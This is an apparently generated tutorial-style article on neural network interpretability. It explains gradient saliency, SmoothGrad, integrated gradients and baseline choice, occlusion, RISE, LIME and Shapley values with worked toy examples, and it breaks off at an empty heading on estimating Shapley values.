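# Interpretability methods for deep neural networks: attribution, the encoding of knowledge, and differences between architectures

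## What a deep network computes and what it means to explain it

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Such networks classify photographs, transcribe speech and generate text. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has about 62 million weights. Anyone with a copy of a network can print all its weights, but a doctor could not learn from the printout why the network labelled a scan as it did. Interpretability researchers look for ways to explain such results. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in terms a person understands, such as regions of an image rather than single pixels. It gives three reasons for wanting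 interpretability: finding failures before they do harm, meeting legal and ethical duties, and learning from the patterns a network has picked up in scientific data.

### From input to output and back

A very small network shows the mechanics. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, passes them through a hidden layer of two neurons, and produces one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

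y = 2h₁ + 5h₂

The multipliers (1 and 3, −1 and 1, 2 and 5) are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes again for each input. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Without it, the two layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and adding more layers wouldn't change that.

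Running the network from input to output is called the forward pass. For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 0 and y is 10. In a classifier, y would be one of several logits, the raw scores for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because of that division, a rise in the logit for "dog" can lower the probability of "cat" even when the logit for "cat" hasn't changed. This is one reason many methods explain the logit rather than the probability.

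The gradient measures how fast y changes when each input changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it by working from the output back to the input and multiplying the effects along each path. At the input (2, 1), the neuron h₂ is off and passes nothing back, so only the path through h₁ contributes. The gradient is 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 for x₂. At the input (1, 2), both neurons are on, and the gradient becomes −3 for x₁ and 11 for x₂. Raising x₁ now lowers the output, even though the weights are the same. Training uses backpropagation to find how an error depends on each weight. Explanation methods keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input.

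### Convolution, recurrence and attention

Real networks differ from this toy in size, and also in how they route information from one part of the input to another.

A convolutional network takes a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, and applies it at every position in an image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map, and each filter produces its own. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write this operation as a matrix. A 3×3 filter fits into a 4×4 image in four positions, so a layer that connected all 16 pixels to all four outputs would need 64 separate weights. In the convolution's matrix, 28 of the 64 entries are zero and the other 36 repeat the filter's nine weights. Pooling layers then shrink each map by keeping the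 largest or the average value in each small window, so a slight shift of the image changes little. Late feature maps are coarse but keep the layout of the image, so a researcher can enlarge one and overlay it on the image as a heatmap. In many designs the last layers are dense, meaning that every activation feeds every neuron, and they turn the maps into logits.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. The most widely used kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), keeps a memory cell c and controls it with three gates. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. With ⊙ for multiplication element by element, the update at step t is:

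cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate z it adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the output function (the tanh in the second line) were the most critical parts. The forget gate also matters for explanation, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the gate's value at every step back through the cell. A gate that stays at 0.9 for twenty steps leaves about 12% of the gradient along that path.

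The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for translation, drops the step-by-step state. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector. From each vector an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and returns the average of the values under those weights:

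Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a key. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, because they change with every input. Each attention layer in the original model ran eight such computations, called heads, in parallel. An MLP layer follows attention. It expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 neurons, applies ReLU, and projects the result back to 512. It processes each position separately, so information passes between positions only through attention. In language models that predict the next token, a mask stops each position from attending to later ones.

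Each of these layers adds its output to the vector at its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and a final matrix turns it into logits over the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, a researcher can therefore split a logit into one term per layer or per head. The individual coordinates of the stream are harder to interpret, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

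Transformers can also process images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides an image of H by W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224×224 image with 16×16 patches yields 196. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, a learned position vector marks its place, and an extra "class" vector at the front collects the information the classifier uses. Before training, the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this. Because it lacks such built-in assumptions, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when both were trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, but the gap closed with much larger training sets. Attention also links distant patches from the first layer on, so the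 vector at a patch's position deep in the network may hold information from anywhere in the image. This makes it harder to tie to a particular region than a value in a convolutional map.

Architectures for text differ just as much in how many steps information takes to travel between distant words. In a recurrent network, information from the first word must survive every intermediate update to reach the last. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that a convolutional network with ordinary filters of width k needs roughly n/k layers to connect the ends of a sequence of n tokens, while attention needs one. Explaining a recurrent network requires following a state through time, whereas the main work in explaining a transformer is finding which of its very many direct links mattered.

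### What an explanation covers, and when it is made

Each gradient of the toy network is a local explanation because it describes the network's behaviour near one input. A global explanation describes the network as a whole. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as ends of a scale, with explanations for groups of similar inputs in between. A local explanation may not hold for the whole network. Someone who had seen only the gradient at (2, 1) might conclude that increasing x₁ always raises the output, but it does not at (1, 2).

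Most methods are post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a network after training it. The alternative is to design a network that people can understand from the start. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts such designs into five families. Networks in one family compute an explicit contribution for each input feature as part of making a prediction, and those in another use simple functions that a person can inspect. Networks in the other three base the decision on concepts with human names, compare the input with learned typical cases, or apply logical rules. Researchers have also tried to make networks easier to understand by training them so that most of their weights are zero.

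Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the real grounds of a prediction, while the constraints that make a network readable can lower its accuracy. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until several experiments cast doubt on this.

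### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers blur the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. If that explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

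*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful heatmap as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. No explanation short enough to read can be fully faithful in the general sense. Selvaraju and colleagues remark in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that one could argue the only fully faithful explanation is the entire description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than as a yes or no.

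Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should not be tested by asking people to judge explanations or by measuring whether explanations help people at a task. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. Against the task-based test, Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting errors, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation.

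One way around the difficulty is to build a network with a known blind spot. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) used VGG16, a standard convolutional design, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower part of its last feature maps to the dense layers. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% for an unrestricted version. The researchers made 100 composite pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip, and generated 100 more with a similar arrangement. They then ran Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces a heatmap from a weighted sum of feature maps.

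Grad-CAM highlighted the blind strip. The strip's share of the map's overall magnitude (a ratio of norms) averaged 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated pictures. Nothing would make a viewer suspicious, because the highlighted area is on an animal of the correct class. The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single coefficient, an average over all positions, so a feature map that matters at the top of the picture also adds highlighting wherever it is active at the bottom. Six of the seven other methods in the test made the same kind of mistake. The exception, HiResCAM, weights each position separately and highlighted nothing in the strip, but it also blanked out a large area that could affect the network's output.

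### Kinds of evidence

For an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers can inspect every activation, but the activations alone don't show which of them the output depended on or what they represent. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results can differ between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this problem as still open. There are several kinds of evidence, each suited to different questions.

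| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Prove a result from the equations of a network or a method | What must hold whenever the assumptions hold? |
| Removing inputs | Delete or replace part of the input and run the network again | Does the output change without this part, given what replaced it? |
| Observing internals | Record activations, or train a small classifier (a probe) on them | What information is present at this point in the network? |
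| Intervening on internals | Switch off or overwrite activations, or edit weights | Does the output depend on this component? |
| Testing where the answer is known | Run a method on a network with a built-in restriction, or on one with random weights as a control | Does the method find what is there and nothing else? |
| Studies of users | Give people explanations and a task | Do people predict, check or correct the network better? |
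| Cases from practice | Follow an audit or a search for a fault | Did the method uncover a real problem that someone could act on? |

Measures of a single kind can still disagree. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained classifiers on 3,064 brain-tumour scans, with and without an extra training objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving consistently when the image is flipped or cropped. With the objective, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Three tests then removed or restored parts of the scan in order of their heat. The new classifier scored better on one, the old classifier scored better on another, and they tied on the third. The experiment used a single dataset and one random seed, so the small differences are weak evidence on their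 own. But earlier researchers had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from material outside the tumour, and an accurate heatmap for a classifier that did so would highlight that material.

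## Explaining an output by its gradients

The simplest attribution for a deep network is the gradient of its output with respect to its input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw heatmaps for an ImageNet classifier. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If pixel i gets brighter by one unit, the score changes by wᵢ, so the size of wᵢ ranks the pixels by influence. A deep network isn't linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the gradient. The saliency of pixel i is therefore

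Mᵢ(x) = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A colour pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes. One backward pass produces the whole map.

To show that the saliency maps held useful information, Simonyan and colleagues used them to find objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels, used a segmentation algorithm to extend the area to pixels of similar colour, and drew a box around the result. This gave an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, with no bounding boxes.

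People who look at a heatmap usually want to know how much each pixel contributed to the score, which can differ greatly from the gradient.

### When the gradient is zero

An input can contribute to a network's output even when its gradient is zero. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds two inputs and caps the result at 1. A network can compute it with a single ReLU neuron, as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change to either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. Yet changing both inputs to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

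Researchers call this saturation, and it can matter even when a function isn't exactly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034.

One early refinement multiplies each gradient by the input value:

(input × gradient)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model without a constant term, wᵢxᵢ is what input i adds to the output. The method also works on the toy network with output y = 2h₁ + 5h₂. At (2, 1) the gradients are 2 and 6, so the scores are 4 and 6, which add up to the output, 10. They add up because the network has no biases (constant terms), so multiplying both inputs by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number too. Most networks have biases, and so does the ReLU version of f. For f at (1, 1), input × gradient again gives both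 inputs a score of zero.

Multiplying by the input has side effects on images too. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is stored as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. An edge in the photograph can also appear in the map even where the gradient has none, which makes the map look sharper than the gradient is.

### Averaging over noise

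Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient jumps around at very small scales, and tested this by moving gradually from one image to a slightly noisier copy that a person couldn't tell apart from it. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed substantially. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the maps:

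SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking SmoothGrad maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. After inspecting 200 images, they judged these maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the speckle might faithfully describe how the network classifies, in which case averaging would remove something real.

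If SmoothGrad's maps keep their plus and minus signs, their average is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, as Sarpong and Commey show. Taking absolute values before averaging breaks this identity. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the average as a series and found the plain gradient plus terms in its higher derivatives. They concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. This conclusion is hard to accept, because blurring a gradient with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ produces exactly this series. In one variable, the first correction is σ²/2 times the second derivative of the gradient, which lowers the gradient's peaks and raises its troughs.

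Seo and colleagues' result about VarGrad is more useful. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) defines VarGrad as the variance, rather than the mean, of the gradient maps for noisy copies of an input. Seo and colleagues found that the gradient itself drops out of the formula, leaving only higher derivatives. For example, f(x) = 3x has a gradient of 3 everywhere, so the variance is zero. VarGrad therefore marks places where the gradient is unstable and can miss a pixel with a strong, steady influence.

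Neither method does much about saturation. Suppose the inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂) range from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2. A noisy copy of (1, 1) has a non-zero gradient only if the noise brings the sum from 2 to below 1, which happens about once in 5,000 draws. With 50 samples, both scores will almost certainly be zero. A larger σ would produce non-zero gradients more often, but also more inputs that cannot occur. A pixel already at full brightness leaves the valid range in half of the draws. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such samples and estimates that this extra noise makes up as much as 12.6% of SmoothGrad maps.

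### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the input instead of only at the input. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

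IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The function's value along the path is min(1, 2α), so both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Each input therefore has an average gradient of 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 1 gives each a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the total rise in the output.

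That the scores add up is no accident of the example. Write g(α) for the network's output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum of the effects of all the features:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the integrated gradients. Hence

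Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The kinks in ReLU networks do no harm here so long as the path crosses them only at isolated points.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps, and the equation can be used to check that sum. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each input in the example gets 0.4. The total is 0.8 when it should be 1, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation system built from LSTMs needed 100 to 1,000. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient.

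Large networks saturate in this way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a convolutional classifier, as its input changes from a baseline to a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the large gradients are all near the baseline.

### The axioms and what breaks them

Sundararajan and colleagues chose to reason from axioms because they could not find a trustworthy experiment. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels fails to lower the output, the attribution method may be wrong, or the network may be behaving oddly on an image unlike any it was trained on. They therefore listed properties that any attribution ought to have. Three matter most:

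- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built inside.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

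Completeness implies sensitivity, since if only one feature changes, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. But completeness is a weak requirement on its own, because a method that always attributed the entire difference to the first pixel would satisfy it.

All the methods described so far satisfy implementation invariance, because a function's derivatives don't depend on how it is implemented. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) contrasts SmoothGrad with DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backward by special rules for each layer and can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. The simpler gradient methods fail the other two axioms, as examples with functions of one variable can show.

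| Method | Scores for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | Sensitivity and completeness | A function that shows the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | Breaks both | min(1, x), baseline 0, input 2: score 0 |
| Input × gradient | 0 and 0 | Breaks both | The same function: score 2 × 0 = 0 |
| SmoothGrad, signs kept | Almost 0 | Breaks both | 1 − (x − 1)², baseline 0, input 1: slopes on either side of the peak cancel |
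| VarGrad | Almost 0 | Breaks both | f(x) = x, baseline 0, input 1: the gradient never varies |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | Satisfies both | None |

Methods other than integrated gradients also satisfy all three axioms. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution, because the total depends only on the endpoints, but the path affects how that total is split between features. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 before x₂ changes, min(1, x₁ + x₂) reaches its cap through x₁ alone, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

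To rule out such results, Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry condition: two features that play the same role in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, must get equal scores. They prove that the straight line from the baseline to the input is the only path that always satisfies this condition. On any other path, two features can start and end with equal values but differ at some stage in between. One can then construct a symmetric function that changes only during that stage and gives the two features unequal scores.

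The proof covers only methods that use one path. Other methods average over many paths, including Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a payoff among players. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

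### Choosing the baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) means that a feature equal to its baseline value always scores zero, so a black object receives no attribution when the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale that Inception V4 recognised, although the attribution map left the black parts of the animal unmarked.

A two-pixel image can illustrate the problem. Let b be the brightness of the background pixel and o the brightness of the object pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose a network detects dark objects by computing max(0, b − o). For a black object on a white background, b = 1 and o = 0, so the output is 1.

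| Baseline | Score for background | Score for object |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output at all three baselines is 0, so each row adds up to 1 and satisfies every axiom. The rows differ because each is measured from a different baseline. The image differs from the black baseline only in the background, and from the white baseline only in the object.

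One argument for a black baseline is that a baseline should represent absence, and absent things should score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for object recognition for roughly this reason. They also advise checking that the network's score at the baseline is near zero, but warn that this check isn't sufficient. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, yet attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope.

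In other data, zero may be far from neutral. A medical network might take blood sugar as an input, and a level of zero would be fatal. If the baseline were also zero, that reading would get an attribution of zero, however much it raised the predicted risk.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several replacements for the black image. A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail in a way people find natural, but it gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids blind spots, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. Random noise is neutral on average, but some pixels will match the input by chance and score close to zero.

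Averaging over many baselines removes those accidental gaps. In the two-pixel example, averaging the black and white rows gives 0.5 to each pixel. The general version, expected gradients, draws a new baseline x′ and a new position α for each sample:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

The user now has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single one. Sarpong and Commey consider some such choice unavoidable. They see dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers don't state which one they used, or when they present the result as the only possible answer. Their checklist for published attributions includes the baseline or its distribution, the exact output explained, the number of steps, and any clipping or absolute values applied before display.

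### Scores for words

In a language model, each token enters as a vector of several hundred numbers. A gradient method returns a score for each number, and the researcher must combine these into a single score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline. No real token has that vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros naturally represents a word with no importance.

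Summing a word's scores keeps completeness and the sign. Taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) discards both, but it stops large positive and negative scores from cancelling. The choice can reverse a ranking. If "not" gets the scores (0.6, −0.5) and "film" gets (0.2, 0.2), "film" ranks higher by sum (0.4 to 0.1), but "not" ranks higher by L2 norm (0.78 to 0.28).

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) used the length because it always beat averaging in the paper's trials. The study computed attributions for existing translation models and fed them into the attention layers of new models during training, to see which attribution method helped most. Saliency, input × gradient and integrated gradients helped less, and less consistently, than attention weights. Input × gradient did well when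 applied to the activations of the encoder's last layer instead of to the token vectors, which suggests that the choice of layer matters as well as the formula. But the attributions were computed partly from the correct translations, and the new models received these attributions at test time too, so the gains show how useful the scores were as hints and are only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

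Gradient methods are also still standard for images. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer variants, including the plain gradient, input × gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and integrated gradients. The gradient methods ran on all eight networks, whereas those built on attention matrices ran on only one. The methods' rankings on the convolutional network did not reliably hold for the transformers. Because the axioms hold for every differentiable network, they could not have been used to predict which method would score best on a given design.

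### What the axioms guarantee

Attributions with known properties can help people find faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. They then found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classifies questions, they found that the word "charles" had become a trigger for predicting a yes-or-no answer.

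The derivation proves that the scores obey the stated rules, but not that the rules capture what a user wants to know. For example, min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 both equal 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input in both cases. But if x₁ drops to 0 while x₂ stays at 1, the first function still equals 1, while the second falls to 0.5. A user therefore can't learn from these scores whether the output would change without x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network applies to them. Other researchers have since proved limits on what attribution scores can reveal, or tested the methods on networks with random weights, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

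## Explaining an output by removing parts of the input

The most direct way to test whether an output depends on part of an input is to remove that part and run the network again. This requires only inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture, even when the model's weights and gradients are secret. Nishankar and colleagues ran three removal methods (occlusion, RISE and LIME) on all eight of their networks.

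Explaining an output by removing parts of the input is difficult because a network that takes a full image must be given something in place of the removed pixels, and because the effect of removing one part can depend on which other parts remain.

### Covering one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an ImageNet classifier was recognising objects or only their surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The drop in the output can serve as a score for the covered part:

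Occlusionᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most strongly activated feature map in a late layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel changed the output most. A strong activation therefore doesn't prove that the output depends on it.

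Occlusion takes one forward pass for each position of the patch that covers part of the image, plus one for the original image. A 32×32 patch that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224×224 image has 25 × 25 = 625 positions.

Occlusion can fail when parts of the input duplicate each other. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion, like the gradient, gives both inputs a score of zero. Occlusion can also overcount when the output depends on parts jointly. For x₁ · x₂² at (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both score 1 and the total is twice the output. Detecting these dependencies requires removing parts in combination.

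### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many regions at once. Their method draws a coarse grid of ones and zeros, in which each cell is 1 with probability p. It enlarges the grid smoothly, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which darkens some regions. The network then classifies the result. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is roughly the average output over the masks that kept it:

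S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σₖ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(λ)

Here I is the image, Mₖ is the k-th mask and E[M] is the average mask value. The method requires N forward passes. Masking each pixel independently would create far more possible masks, and small scattered changes can make a classifier's output jump. Smoothly enlarging smaller masks reduces both problems but leaves many pixels partly dimmed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that describing S as an average over masks that keep the pixel is therefore exact only if one ignores the enlargement step.

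Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a photograph of sheep in which a standard classifier, ResNet50, also detected a cow. The RISE maps showed that the network recognised only the white sheep as sheep and mistook the black one for a cow.

Only the differences between RISE scores are informative, because an input that the network ignores can still have a nonzero score. With p = ½, both inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂) score 1, but a third input that the network ignores would score 0.75, because three out of four masks keep at least one of x₁ and x₂.

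### Fitting a linear formula around one input

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the network with a simple formula that is meant to hold only near the input in question. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make N copies, each with a random subset of the parts switched off. In an image, those patches turn grey.
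3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not. Choose the coefficients that minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², and allow at most K parts to have a non-zero coefficient.

The coefficients are the scores. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took around 10 minutes.

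Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a support vector machine (not a deep network) that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would fail on text from other sources, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

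LIME's scores depend on σ, which controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as inputs are removed. If each removal halves the weight, the best linear fit to min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) gives each input a score of 1/3. If each removal divides the weight by ten, each input scores only 0.09, because the copy with both inputs missing has little effect on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that the chosen parts cannot explain some behaviour. For example, no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

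### Deriving the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that the weights in such a fit should follow from stated principles. Their framework, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, with the n features as the players. The payoff v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. The classic derivation uses four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** this is completeness under its game-theory name, measured from the output with no features present.
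- **Symmetry:** two features that always add the same amount, whatever else is present, get equal scores.
- **Null feature:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

To show why only one rule satisfies all four, we first subtract a constant from v so that it is 0 when no features are present. For any non-empty set T of features, we define u_T as the function that equals 1 when every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise. Every v is a sum of these functions, each multiplied by a coefficient c_T. We find the coefficients for single features first, then for larger sets. Each c_T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all smaller sets inside T.

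The axioms settle how to divide a single term c_T · u_T. Features outside T get nothing, those inside T get equal shares, and the shares add up to c_T, so each is c_T / |T|. By additivity, the score of feature i in the full function must be

φᵢ = Σ c_T / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, either input alone gives an output of 1, so c₁ = c₂ = 1. Both together also give 1, so c₁₂ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Each input's score is therefore 1 − ½ = 0.5.

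The same numbers come from adding the features one at a time in random order and crediting each with the change in output when it arrives. The term c_T · u_T changes only when the last member of T arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last, which again gives c_T / |T| on average. Grouping the orderings by the set S already present gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

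Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value using consistency in place of additivity. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall.

They also compared the scores with people's judgements. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. For the patient with both, occlusion would give each symptom 2 − 5 = −3, whereas the Shapley value is 1 for each. Thirty people divided the credit between the symptoms, and their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This agreement makes Shapley values plausible, but it is little evidence of whether they are faithful to the model.

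### Estimating Shapley values

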